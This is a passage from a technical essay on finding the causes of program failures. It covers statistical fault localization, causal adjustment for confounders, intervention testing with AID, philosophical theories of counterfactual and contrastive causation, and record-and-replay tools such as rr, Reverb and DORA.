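Many of the highest-ranked predicates still described the same defect. To remove the repetition, the method takes the top predicate, discards every run in which it was true, ranks the remaining predicates again and repeats. Discarding those runs imitates fixing the defect, because related predicates also lose most of their failing runs. The procedure reduced the list to 21 predicates.

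Seven of the nine defects caused failures, and the first eight predicates on the list covered all seven. The list included a predicate for the rarest of the seven, even though that predicate was true in only 144 of the failing runs with that defect. Of the other two defects, one never occurred and the other occurred but did no visible harm.

The researchers judged that these predicates would lead an engineer to the defects, but this is weak evidence because they already knew what the defects were. Their results for the image-processing program `exif` are more convincing. The method pointed to three previously unknown crashing defects, and the researchers needed less than twenty minutes to find and verify the cause of each one. In one case the program crashed while saving data, but the predicate was in the code for loading it, which had returned too early and left a pointer without a value.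 The list of function calls in progress at the time of the crash did not include the loading code, which had finished long before.

In all their case studies, a predicate stood out after it had been true in 10 to 40 failing runs. This took from 100 total runs for a common defect to 21,000 for a very rare one.

### Scoring lines by which tests execute them

Standard testing tools can record which lines each test executes. Tarantula, a method that Jones and Harrold (2005) evaluate in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, needs only these records and the test results. It scores each line *s* as follows:

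suspiciousness(*s*) = (failed(*s*)/totalfailed) / (passed(*s*)/totalpassed + failed(*s*)/totalfailed)

Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute line *s*. The score is 1 if only failing tests execute the line and 0 if only passing tests do.

If we treat the 100 runs above as tests, lines 1 and 2 score 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, because every run executes them. Lines 3, 4 and 6 score (10/15)/(0 + 10/15) = 1, and line 5 scores (4/15)/(0 + 4/15) = 1. These four lines are equally suspicious, and none of them is the condition that separates the crashes on line 6 from the other runs.

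Tarantula allows for lucky runs, in which the faulty line runs but the test still passes. Jones and Harrold apply it to the same faulty median program that Abou Assi and colleagues use to illustrate such luck. The faulty line runs in the only failing test and in one of the five passing tests, so its score is 1/(1/5 + 1) = 0.83, the highest of any line. A stricter method that cleared every line a passing test executed would have missed it.

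Jones and Harrold then tried Tarantula on 122 faulty versions of seven small C programs. A programmer reading the lines from most to least suspicious would reach the defect within the first 1% of the code for 14% of the versions, and within the first 10% for 56%. For the best earlier method, by Cleve and Zeller, the figures were at most 5% and 36%. That method experiments on the program by copying parts of its memory from one run to another. It took between three minutes and two hours per program on average, compared with 76 seconds or less for Tarantula. So a correlation can be a better guide to the defect than an experiment, at least when, as here, there are thousands of tests and only one defect.

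On a larger program with 6,218 lines of executable code, the defect was in the first 10% of the code to read for 87% of the faulty versions, but 10% is still more than 600 lines. The figures also assume that a programmer recognises the defect as soon as she reads it, which Jones and Harrold did not test with people.

*How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) compares 17 kinds of record on 310 faults from 20 open-source projects. Scalar pairs, which Liblit and colleagues used twenty years earlier, were among the strongest. The study recommends that fault localization use a larger and more varied set of records, not just a record of which lines ran.

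### When a common cause makes correct code look guilty

Line 5 in the fragment only prints a message, yet Tarantula gives it the highest possible score. The missing record is a confounder because it causes the program both to run line 5 and to crash.

Increase prevents this mistake by comparing runs that reached the same point, but using it can lead to others, such as blaming the low-memory warning from the earlier example. The warning came before all 50 crashes in 1,000 runs but caused none of them. If every run checks whether to write the warning, its Increase is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

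Liblit and colleagues found a similar problem in MOSS. One of their older methods, logistic regression, favoured predicates such as `i > 20`, where `i` was the length of the command line. Users who set many options type longer commands and are also more likely to trigger code that rarely runs. Long commands were therefore associated with crashes from many different defects, but were useless for finding any one of them.

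Baah analysed the existing scores in a 2012 dissertation, *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization*, and concluded that they identify the parts of a program most associated with failures, not the causes. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) had already proposed a remedy that applies Pearl's back-door criterion to a program dependence graph to choose what to hold fixed. The graph shows which statements decide whether others run and which supply data to others. The criterion requires a set of variables that blocks every path by which a common cause could link the candidate to the failure, and that includes nothing the candidate affects.

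They then estimate the effect of executing a statement with a linear model. A simple model of this kind is

Y = α + τT + βC + ε.

Y is 1 if the run failed, T is 1 if the run executed the statement, and C is 1 if the run executed the condition that controls the statement. τ is the estimated effect, and ε is random variation.

The controlling condition for line 5 is on line 4, which ten runs reached. All ten crashed, whether they went on to print the message (four runs) or not (six runs), so τ is 0. Without C in the model, line 5 would seem to raise the risk of a crash by 89 percentage points, from 11 in 96 to 4 in 4.

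No such adjustment can rule out line 3 as a cause. Every run with a missing record sets `x` to 0 there and no other run does, so we cannot use the records of past runs to separate the effect of the assignment from that of the missing record. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold discuss this problem in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*. A causal analysis needs tests that execute a statement and comparable tests that do not, and a real test suite may not contain both.

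In experiments, Baah and colleagues found that their model made fault localization significantly more effective. *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics* (2012) extends the adjustment from statements to predicates. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) combines predicates with the values of variables. All these methods depend on what the records contain. A programmer who can run the program again can clear line 3 more simply, by deleting it and seeing whether the program still crashes.

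### Switching suspects off in groups

Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, use correlations to choose the suspects and experiments to test them. Their method, AID, is for programs that sometimes fail and sometimes succeed on the same input, often because of timing. It has four steps:

1. Run the program many times and keep only the predicates that were true in every failing run and in no successful run.
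2. Put them in order of time. If A came before B in every run that had both, A may have caused B. Some of these links will be false, but later experiments can remove them.
3. Switch off a group of predicates, which means forcing the program to behave at those points as it did in the successful runs, and run it again.
4. Drop the predicates that the result rules out, choose another group and repeat.

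AID switches predicates off by fault injection, which testers normally use to cause errors on purpose. If two threads use the same data at the same time, AID can add a lock that makes one wait. If a function finishes too early, AID can add a delay, and if it returns the wrong value, AID can substitute the right one. A function that only looks up an average salary can safely return 50 without looking it up, but if a function that should update a salary reports success without updating it, other parts of the program may fail. Developers therefore have to mark the functions that change nothing, and AID alters return values only in those.

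If the program still fails with a group of predicates switched off, AID rules out the whole group. If the failure stops, the group contains at least one cause, and AID divides it to find out which. A run can also rule out predicates outside the group. In an example with 11 predicates, switching off the third made the tenth disappear too, but the program still failed, so AID ruled out both. It doesn't rule out earlier predicates this way, because switching off a later one may have blocked their effect. AID needed eight rounds for this example, compared with 11 for testing each predicate separately.

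Fariha and colleagues tested AID on six programs with known intermittent failures: Npgsql, which connects applications to a database, an application built on Kafka, another built on Cosmos DB, and three programs internal to Microsoft. They compared AID with ordinary group testing, which also switches off groups of predicates and divides them but treats the predicates as unrelated. Group testing needs up to about D log₂ N rounds to find D causes among N predicates.

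| Program | Predicates that separate the runs perfectly | Predicates on the causal path | Rounds with AID | Rounds with group testing (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka application | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Cosmos DB application | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BuildAndTest | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| HealthTelemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

All 292 predicates correlated perfectly with the failure, but only 29 were on a causal path to it. The other 263 were side effects or coincidences.

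The comparison of rounds unfairly favors AID because it sets the rounds AID actually used against the most that group testing could need. In a fairer test on thousands of artificial programs with known causes, the worst case was 52 rounds for AID and 217 for group testing.

For Npgsql, the researchers recorded 50 successful and 50 failing runs. AID traced the crash to two threads sharing an index variable. One thread increased the index while the other was reading it, so the second thread tried to access an element past the end of an array, and the program did not handle the resulting error. This matched the explanation of the developer who had reported the problem. The three Microsoft programs had been failing on and off for months, and their developers had not found the exact causes. Those developers confirmed AID's explanations.

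AID assumes that each failure has a single root cause, which leads to the failure through the same steps every time. If a program has several defects, someone must first group its failures, for example by where the program crashed. AID also keeps only predicates that correlate perfectly with failure, which can exclude the defect itself. In the sorting program `sample`, the faulty call on line 35 runs every time, even when the output is right, so AID would discard it in the first step. AID could keep a predicate about the memory cell after the array, such as whether it holds a number smaller than the largest one the user typed, but the programmer would have to work back from there to line 35.

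## Stating the claim so that a run can test it

Once a programmer has a suspected cause X, she wants to know whether the program would have failed without it. Before she can test this by running the program, she has to decide which behaviour counts as the failure, what exactly X covers, and what to replace X with. Two programmers who decide differently can test the same program on the same input and name different causes without either making a mistake.

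### Which effect counts as the failure

When the sorting program `sample` prints 0 11 instead of 11 14, the stray 0 comes from `a[2]`, the memory cell just after its two-cell array. Cleve and Zeller changed `a[2]` from 0 to 7 at the start of the sorting routine, and the failing run then printed 7 11. In the run `sample 9 8 7`, where `a[2]` holds the 7 that the user typed, they changed it to 0, and the program printed 0 8 9. They concluded that the 0 in `a[2]` causes the failure.

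They are right if the failure is that the program prints a zero. But 7 11 is also the wrong output for 11 and 14. If the failure is that the output is wrong, their change did not remove it. A value of 14 or more would have removed it, because that value stays in the last cell, which the program does not print.

| Value of `a[2]` | Output | Prints a zero | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0 11 | Yes | Yes |
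| 7 | 7 11 | No | Yes |
| 13 | 11 13 | No | Yes |
| 14 or more | 11 14 | No | No |

"Prints a zero" is a poor description of this failure, since a correct sorting program also prints a zero whenever the user types one. Zeller warns in his lecture slides, *Causes and Effects*, that describing a failure by a single aspect can lead to causes that are too simple. But if the failure includes the program's entire state, the causes become very detailed.

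The second problem also arises in philosophy, where an event is called fragile if it could not have happened at a different time or in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on counterfactual theories gives the example of a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. If the victim's death is a fragile event, then eating dinner was one of its causes, because without dinner he would have died sooner, and that would have been a different death. In the same way, if a programmer defines a failure as a crash at one exact millisecond, any log message that slightly delayed the program becomes a cause of the crash. It is better to treat the crash and its timing as separate effects. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett does this with a forest that burns in February but would have burned in January if it had not rained in December, where the rain caused the delay but not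 the fire.

A programmer who reads each output will notice that 7 11 is still wrong, but a script that tries hundreds of changes needs a rule for judging the outputs. Lecture notes from the University of Washington distinguish between testing whether the program works correctly and testing whether it fails in the same way as before. Testing only whether it works can lead to the wrong defect. In an example from another University of Washington lecture, a binary search through a program's versions ends at version 13. The programmer repairs the defect there, but the original failure remains because version 13 had failed in a different way and for a different reason.

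The second test alone can also mislead, because a script that looks for a zero would accept 7 11 as a success. Cleve and Zeller's method allows for three outcomes, which avoids both mistakes if the programmer defines them well. For `sample 11 14`, the output 11 14 is a pass, 0 11 is the original failure, and anything else is unresolved. An unresolved result means she has changed the failure without removing it, so she should try another replacement or look at the run herself. For crashes, the script could compare the error type and message, but she would still have to decide whether a crash at a different line is the same failure.

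### What exactly the candidate is

The claim "`a[2]` caused the wrong output" could mean that the cause was the cell holding 0, holding some number below 14, or holding a number at all. *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) discusses a similar choice in the well-known example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. She pecks at a scarlet patch. Saying that she pecked because it was scarlet wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson patch, while saying that she pecked because it was coloured wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a green one. "Because it was red" contains the right amount of detail, and philosophers call such a cause proportional to its effect.

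The proportional cause of the wrong output of `sample` is that `a[2]` was less than 14, while the proportional cause of the printed zero is that `a[2]` was 0. A programmer therefore has to choose the effect before she can decide how to describe the candidate cause.

The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies accept only proportional causes as genuine. *The Non-occurrence of Events* objects that this would make many ordinary claims false. Drinking hemlock would not have caused Socrates' death, for example, because other poisons would also have killed him. The paper instead treats proportionality as a mark of a good explanation, which suits debugging better. "`a[2]` was 0" is a true and useful first finding, and the programmer can widen it to "less than 14" after a few more runs with other values.

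A loose description can also combine two candidates that need separate tests. In an example from Zeller's slides, a program calculates a number, stores it in the variable `a` and prints "a = 0". Here "`a` is zero" could refer to the value in memory or to the digit on the screen. When the programmer sets `a` to 1 just before the print statement, the program still prints "a = 0", so the value of `a` is not the cause. The print statement uses `%d`, a format for whole numbers, although `a` can hold fractions. With the calculated value and `%f`, the format for fractions, the program prints 3.14, so the value in memory was not zero.

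### What takes the candidate's place

In a thought experiment, we can suppose that an event did not happen without saying what happened instead. But a programmer who removes the 0 has to replace it with another value, because a memory cell always contains something.

Philosophers have a version of this problem. The smallest change that prevents an event usually replaces it with one that is almost the same. If Socrates had drunk slightly less hemlock, that exact act of drinking would not have occurred, but he would still have died. Changing `a[2]` from 0 to 1 likewise changes too little, since `sample` then prints 1 11. In his later work, Lewis therefore said that we imagine the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history". L. A. Paul and Ned Hall asked what would be left in its place, and whether that would be a void. *The Non-occurrence of Events* answers that we should remove only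 the features of the cause that matter in the context and otherwise stay as close as possible to what happened. The effect counts as absent if it lacks one feature that matters.

To test whether a candidate caused the failure, programmers usually delete it, alter it or substitute a default value. These changes can give different answers, as they do for the faulty call on line 35 of `sample`, where the number of cells to sort should be `argc - 1`.

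| Change to line 35 | Output for 11 14 | Output for 9 8 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (passes `argc`) | 0 11 | 7 8 9 |
| Delete the call | 11 14 | 9 8 7 |
| Pass the default value 0 | 11 14 | 9 8 7 |
| Pass `argc + 1` | 0 11 | Depends on what is in memory |
| Pass `argc - 1` | 11 14 | 7 8 9 |

Deleting the call stops the failure, so the call was a but-for cause of it. But the program no longer sorts anything, and its output is right only because the user happened to type 11 and 14 in order. The experiment does not show what was wrong with the call. If the call passes `argc + 1` instead, the failure remains, but this does not rule out the argument as a cause, because the new value is wrong too.

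Deletion works best for things the program can do without. Zeller's slides describe a program that complains about line 37 of its configuration file and then crashes. When the programmer moves the file out of the way, the complaints stop but the program still crashes, so the file did not cause the crash.

A default value keeps the program running where deletion would break it, but it is never neutral. For example, 0 means "sort nothing" as the second argument on line 35, but would change nothing as a replacement for the content of `a[2]`, which is already 0. Values from a successful run have a similar weakness. Cleve and Zeller took their 7 from the run with 9, 8 and 7, but in the run with 11 and 14 it is another stray number.

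### Saying "X rather than Y"

Contrastive accounts of causation make the replacement part of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Her stealing the cake rather than a Bath bun caused the illness, because she would have been fine if she had stolen the bun. Her stealing the cake rather than buying it did not cause the illness, because she would have been just as ill if she had paid for it.

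*The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three main ways to add a contrast to a causal claim. The first, inspired by Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation, adds a contrast only to the effect. The second, based on Hitchcock's work on probability, adds one only to the cause. The third, Jonathan Schaffer's, adds one to each, so the full claim is "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*".

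Schaffer's version suits debugging because it describes an experiment. One such claim is that passing `argc` rather than `argc - 1` caused `sample` to print 0 11 rather than 11 14. The programmer tests it by passing `argc - 1` and checking whether `sample` prints 11 14. Schaffer's version also removes the apparent disagreement about `a[2]`. The output was wrong rather than right because the cell held 0 rather than 1961, but not because it held 0 rather than 7.

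Robert Northcott's *Causation and contrast classes* allows a class of alternatives to the cause and another to the effect. He argues that causation is well defined only if either all of the alternatives to the cause are related in the right way to the alternatives to the effect, or none are. The claim that 0 rather than some other number caused the wrong output fails this condition, because replacing 0 with 7 leaves the output wrong, while replacing it with 1961 makes it right. The claim meets the condition if the alternatives to 0 are limited to numbers of 14 or more.

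Schaffer, in *Contrastive causation in the law*, recommends that lawyers use the approach to make their causal questions more explicit. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, also find it useful in those two sciences, though for different reasons.

The main objection to contrastive accounts is that almost anything becomes a cause if the contrast is extreme enough. For example, a program's printing its version number, rather than deleting its input file, would count as a cause of its finishing successfully. Contrastivists can reply that this claim is true but irrelevant. But *The Non-occurrence of Events* points out that we then need to know which contrasts are relevant, so the reply doesn't solve the problem.

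### The closest world without the failure

Zeller defines "the" cause of a failure as a minimal difference between the actual world and the closest possible world in which the failure does not occur. He applies this definition separately to a program's input, state and code.

Cleve and Zeller illustrate all three with a crash in version 2.95.2 of GCC, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. It crashed on a ten-line program called `fail.c`:

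- **Input:** without the characters `+ 1.0` in `fail.c`, GCC compiles the program normally.
- **State:** GCC stores the program it is translating as a tree. In the failing run, one node of the tree is its own grandchild, so GCC follows the links in a circle until it crashes. Without this circular link, it does not crash.
- **Code:** GCC creates the circle by calling a function with two arguments that share a part. Its developers repaired the defect by passing a copy of that part.

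Removing `+ 1.0` leaves almost everything else as it was. Electricity is a but-for cause of the crash, but it is not a minimal difference because cutting the power would change much more.

Zeller uses closeness differently than Lewis does in his theory of causation. Lewis starts with a candidate cause and removes it, and by his test electricity is as much a cause of the crash as `+ 1.0` is. Zeller starts with the effect and looks at what differs in the closest world without it.

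Zeller compares his rule to Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, and uses it to set aside excuses such as "the compiler doesn't work" or "the CPU must be wrong". The rule is a good guide to what to test first, but it doesn't prove such excuses false. The compiler was at fault in the `fail.c` example, and Zeller admits that in 20 years of programming he found two defects in the GNU compiler, one in a processor and one in the definition of C++.

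### Closeness depends on how we measure it

Zeller's definition gives no way to measure closeness. In his slides, he places changes to the input, state and code close to the actual world, and changes to the operating system, compiler and processor further away. But he also notes that a world with a repaired GCC compiler may be closer than one with a different input.

The answer also depends on what the programmer allows to vary. If she varies only the input to GCC, she will find `+ 1.0` as the cause, although it is valid C. *Isolating Cause–Effect Chains*, a chapter of the textbook *Why Programs Fail*, discusses such findings under the heading "useless causes", because a difference in the input can give few clues to the error.

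*Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2004) defines the distance between two runs as the number of inputs, assignments and conditions whose values differ. Groce's tool searches for the successful run closest to the failing one.

Groce's example is a short program that should store the smallest of three numbers in `least` and the largest in `most`. At the end it checks that `least` is not greater than `most`. When the second number is smaller than `least`, a faulty line stores it in `most` instead of `least`. The following table uses smaller numbers than Groce's.

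| Inputs | `least` | `most` | Check | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 7 | 7 | 3 | Fails | 3 and 9 |
| 9, 3, 0 | 0 | 3 | Passes | 0 and 9 |
| 9, 8, 7 | 7 | 8 | Passes | 7 and 9 |

The two successful runs tie as the closest to the failing one, each differing from it in four recorded values. We would blame the third number if we compared the failing run with one of them, and the second if we compared it with the other. Groce acknowledges that many runs can tie in this way. He proves that, by his measure, the failure depends causally on the differences between the failing run and any closest successful one, so when runs tie, there are several correct answers.

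None of them is much help here. In both successful runs, `most` is still wrong and the check passes by luck. Groce's measure favours such runs because they require few changes, and the check is too weak to rule them out. A stricter definition of the failure, such as "`least` or `most` has the wrong value", would have excluded them.

`sample` has a tie too. At the start of the sorting routine, a programmer can get the output 11 14 by changing only `size` from 3 to 2, or by changing only `a[2]` from 0 to 1961. Each is a minimal difference of one variable, so counting the changed variables does not show which one is infected. The infection is in `size`. Cleve and Zeller point out that `a[2]` is a cause without being infected, since it lies outside the array and no value there is wrong.

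It may seem that Lewis's theory could supply the right measure, but his criteria are about something else. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, ranks them as follows:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which every fact matches exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
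4. Give little or no weight to facts that match only approximately, even if they matter greatly to us.

Lewis developed this ranking in response to an objection by the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world where he presses it but the signal fails in the wire looks much more like ours than a world where the war happens. Lewis still counts the world with the war as closer, because the failed signal requires an extra violation of the laws of nature and makes later events match ours only approximately. He warns against relying on offhand judgments of similarity and says we should look for a measure that agrees with the counterfactual claims we already know to be true.

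Groce's measure breaks the fourth rule because it counts every later value that differs as a result of the change. A small change with large consequences therefore counts as far from the actual run. For Lewis, those consequences should hardly add to the distance, because they are what we want to find out.

Lewis's criteria don't include the length of an edit either. When a programmer pauses `sample` and changes `size` from 3 to 2, everything up to that moment stays as it was. Someone would have had to type something different before compiling the program for line 35 to have read `argc - 1` all along. By Lewis's criteria, the change in memory is therefore closer to the actual run, even though the edit to line 35 is only a few characters long and is the one that repairs the program.

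Applying Lewis's criteria to Zeller's question would also give a strange answer. The closest world without the failure would match ours for as long as possible, so the right numbers might appear in the array just before the program prints it. The "cause" would then be the last wrong state before the output, even if the defect was far from it. Lewis designed his criteria to work out what follows from a given change, not to choose which change to make.

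## Running the program again without the candidate cause

Once a programmer has chosen a change, she has to find out what the program would have done with it, and she can do this by rerunning the program itself. Historians cannot rerun the past, and scientists who simulate it may leave out something important. Zeller therefore calls debugging the only scientific discipline that can claim to deal with "actual causality", by which he means causes in the real thing rather than in a model of it.

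He writes that a program is under total control only "given the right means", and that without determinism "there is no way to prove causality". The sorting program `sample` has this problem because its failure depends on a leftover 0 in the memory cell after the array. If that cell held 1961 on the next run, the program would print 11 14 whatever the programmer had changed, and she would think her edit had fixed the failure.

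Zeller's *Why does my program fail?* (2002) says that proving causality takes two experiments, one in which the cause occurs and the effect follows, and one in which neither occurs. Tools that record and replay runs have largely solved the first experiment. The second is harder because it needs a run that never took place.

### What makes two runs differ

A processor that starts from the same memory and executes the same instructions nearly always gets the same result. Runs differ because of what reaches the program from outside and because its threads take turns in a different order. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free Mozilla tool that records a program's run on Linux and replays it. The table lists the main sources of variation and how rr deals with each.

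| Source | How it can change a run | What rr does |
|---|---|---|
| Thread order | One thread deletes a record before another has read it | Runs one thread at a time and records each switch |
| Clock | A request times out in one run but not in the next | Records every time that the program reads |
| Random numbers | A game deals different cards | Records numbers from the operating system and patches a library that uses the processor's own generator |
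| Memory addresses | A program that orders objects by address visits them in a different order | Puts each block of memory back at its old address |
| Memory contents | `sample` finds 0 or 1961 after its array | Reproduces the program's memory exactly |
| Files and network replies | A bank's reply gets lost | Records the data that the program received |
| Other programs and users | Another customer buys the last item first | Records what reaches the program and blocks the common kinds of memory sharing with outside programs |

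In parallel programs, some of this variation is intentional. *Execution replay and debugging* gives the example of processes that compete for a semaphore, a kind of lock. Nothing in the code determines which process gets it first.

### Recording a run and playing it back

rr draws a boundary between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. It saves what crosses the boundary and lets the processor work out the rest again:

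1. The programmer starts the program under rr. Whenever the program asks the kernel for something, such as the contents of a file, the kernel answers as usual and rr saves the answer.
2. rr saves the point at which it switches from one thread to another. To identify that point, it counts the conditional branches (instructions that choose between two paths) that the processor has completed, and notes the values in the processor's registers.
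3. During replay, the processor executes the program's own instructions again. When the program reaches a request to the kernel, rr skips the request and copies in the saved answer. Nothing opens the file or sends the message a second time.
4. rr switches threads at the saved points, so they interfere with each other exactly as they did before.

After recording a failing run, the programmer can replay it as often as she likes. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, O'Callahan called record and replay "all or nothing", because a tool that misses one source of variation will probably produce a different run.

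O'Callahan and colleagues measured how much rr slowed tasks on a four-core laptop. A value of 1.49× means the task took 1.49 times as long as it did without rr.

| Task | Normal time | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 15,200 files | 1.04 s | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Compiling a program | 20.99 s | 7.85× | 11.93× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 32.73 s | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 23.74 s | 1.49× | 1.01× |
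| Network test of the file server Samba | 31.75 s | 1.57× | 1.23× |

Compiling slows down the most under rr because it normally uses several cores at once. Confining it to one core makes it 3.36 times slower even without rr. It also starts 2,430 processes, most of them too short-lived to benefit from rr's faster way of recording. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) criticises rr for producing large logs and slowing down parallel work. O'Callahan and colleagues measured up to 19 megabytes of compressed data per second, excluding copied files, and report that storage has not been a problem for their users.

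A more serious drawback for someone investigating a rare failure is that rr can prevent it. rr makes threads take turns on one core, where they interfere with each other less often than on several cores, so a program may fail every day in normal use and never under rr. The developers added a "chaos mode" that switches between threads more randomly, which triggers many more failures. It still can't trigger failures that occur only when changes to memory become visible to different cores in different orders.

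### The run that nobody recorded

The but-for test needs a run without the candidate cause, but a recording contains it. O'Callahan (2016) observes that almost any change in a program's path changes the count of conditional branches from the recorded one. Removing a cause of failure usually changes the path, so rr cannot use its log to replay the changed program. Other replay tools have similar limits. According to Rogue Wave's *How ReplayEngine Works*, commands that change a variable's value do not work in replay. *Replay Debugging* (Honarmand and Torrellas, 2014) presents a tool that lets programmers add code to inspect the program and print what they find, but not alter its state or instructions. A programmer can use such tools to look for candidate causes, but not to run the program without one.

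Some tools do let a changed program continue, and their designers have to decide what it receives when it requests something that isn't in the log. In the double charge, for example, a shop's program repeated a payment request after the bank's reply to the first one got lost. If the programmer replaces the retry with a query about whether the bank has already charged the card, the log will contain no reply, because the original program never sent that query.

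| Option | What the changed program gets | What the option assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing, so the test has no result | Nothing about the missing reply |
| Reuse the nearest recorded value | The reply to the retry, "payment accepted" | The reply would have been the same for a different request |
| Ask the live bank | "Charged twice" | The bank's records are as they would have been at that moment without the retry |
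| Simulate the bank | "Charged once", if the simulation includes the first charge | The simulation behaves like the bank |

Querying the real bank gives the wrong answer here, because its records contain the second charge, which is an effect of the retry that the programmer removed. If the changed program sent a payment request instead of a query, a live run would also charge the customer again. The programmer can answer the but-for question only by using the simulation, and only if it has been built correctly.

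*SCOPE* (2026) takes the first option, for programs that make a machine grasp and place objects. It compares each request an edited program makes with the recording, stops at the first difference and certifies nothing about that run. This is a cautious way to confirm that an edit has left a successful run unchanged, but a poor way to test a cause of failure. If someone corrected `sample` and replayed it under the same rule, the first different request could well be the one to print 11 14 instead of 0 11, and the replay would then stop just as the failure disappeared.

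*SpaceTime Programming* (2026) describes a system that gives the changed program the recorded return values of selected functions in their original order, and calls the real function once those values run out. Because the values are supplied in order, if an edit removes the first of three calls to the same function, the second call gets the value recorded for the first, and the third gets the value recorded for the second.

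Reverb, a debugger for web applications, limits this kind of slippage by starting afresh with each event, such as a mouse click. Netravali and Mickens (2019), in *Reverb*, give the example of a program that used five random numbers while handling one event and five more while handling the next. If an edit makes the first event use only two, the second event still starts with the sixth number, as it did originally. Their rules for requests that the log cannot answer depend on the kind of request:

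- For an extra random number, Reverb generates a new one.
- For an extra reading of the clock, it makes up a time earlier than the next recorded one.
- For a new message to a server that is part of the replay, it runs the server's code and uses a model of network delays to decide when the reply arrives.
- For a new message to any other server, it can stop or contact the live server.

Reverb never generates new clicks or key presses, because its designers had no reasonable model of what the user would have wanted instead. It replays the original ones even if the edited page looks different. Li, Kraft and colleagues (2023) note the same difficulty in *R3* for a shop that reruns old orders at double the price, since some customers might not have bought the item at that price.

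Netravali and Mickens admit that their method is unsound because an edited program may misbehave in arbitrary ways. They argue that ordinary testing is unsound too, because tests can pass and still miss a case. This is a fair defence of Reverb as a tool for trying out repairs. It is a weaker defence of using Reverb to answer the but-for question about one particular run, because a wrongly chosen input can reverse the answer.

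Zeller's claim therefore applies best to a program such as a compiler, which reads a file, runs without outside interaction and stops. A rerun without the candidate cause uses the real program, which is a large advantage over using a model. But if the program depends on a bank, a clock or a user, some of its input during the rerun comes from a model or a guess. Programs that interact with their surroundings are harder to test this way, and AI agents are harder still because, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the recorded state does not identify which later events a changed step has made invalid.

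### Searching for the closest run

A tool can look for the run of the changed program that differs least from the recorded one, instead of using a separate rule for each kind of request. *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) describes such a tool, called DORA. The run it looks for resembles Lewis's closest possible world, but with a definite measure of distance. Each event that matches the log lowers a run's score by 3, each event that the changed program adds or leaves out raises it by 1, and DORA chooses the run with the lowest score.

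Their example is a program that prints the current time. The programmer changes it to write the time to a file instead. The original log has 90 events. In the replay that DORA selects, 88 of them match, the program leaves out two and adds five, so the cost is

−3 × 88 + 2 + 5 = −257.

The request for the time is among the matches, so the changed program writes the time of the original run to the file. When the program does something unexpected, DORA can either treat the event as new or assume that the program has skipped part of the log and look for the same event further on. It first tries the option that takes less work and returns to the others if necessary.

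No tool can find the closest run in every case. The tool would have to run the changed program, which might never stop, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will stop. Even where the search is possible in principle, there are far too many combinations of inputs and thread orders to try. DORA searches only additions and deletions, and it may not find the best result.

Like Groce's distance between runs, the measure also has the weakness of counting the consequences of a change as part of the distance. DORA favors an interpretation that brings the run back to the log. This works well for an added print statement, after which the program should carry on as before. But when the programmer removes a real cause, the correct later events may differ from those in the log. Viennot and colleagues describe an attack that adds an entry to a database. A patched version does not add it,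 so every later entry gets a different number than it has in the log, and DORA fails to find the closest run.

If the original program crashed and the changed one does not, it reaches the end of the log, and DORA then lets it continue live. DORA did this with the web server Nginx and the proxy server Squid, whose patched versions survived the recorded attacks and could handle new requests.

### Keeping the unlucky order

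Thread order needs special care, because a rerun can succeed just because its threads happened to run in an order that avoids the failure. Li and colleagues use the example of a defect in Moodle, an online learning platform. Moodle checks whether a user is already subscribed to a forum and then, in a separate step, adds the subscription. If two requests for the same user arrive together, both can check before either adds a subscription, and the user ends up subscribed twice.

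Suppose a programmer changes the second step so that it cannot create a duplicate, then sends the two requests again. If the first request finishes before the second starts, there is one subscription, but the old code would have produced the same result, so the rerun doesn't show whether the change worked. R3, a tool that Li and colleagues built for applications that keep their shared data in a database, avoids this problem. For each transaction (a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole), it records which earlier transactions were visible when that transaction started. It then runs the new code with the transactions in their original order and with the same ones overlapping.

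Li and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no ground truth" for events that did not originally occur. Keeping the order fixed assumes that the edit would not have changed it, which may be false because faster code might have finished the first request before the second arrived. The assumption is still sensible for this test, because the programmer wants to know whether the unprotected second step led to the duplicate. If the order changes along with the code, she cannot tell which change made the difference.

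### When the edit itself hides the failure

An edit that removes the candidate cause can have other effects. Deleting a line that writes to a log makes a thread faster, and adding a variable can move others in memory. When Viennot and colleagues changed their small program to write to a file, the library code that opens files also requested more memory from the kernel. Honarmand and Torrellas point out that changes in memory addresses matter even with a single thread, if the program orders its data by address. Observing a program can also change its behavior. O'Callahan and colleagues sometimes run a program one instruction at a time to find errors in rr, and report that this can make the errors disappear.

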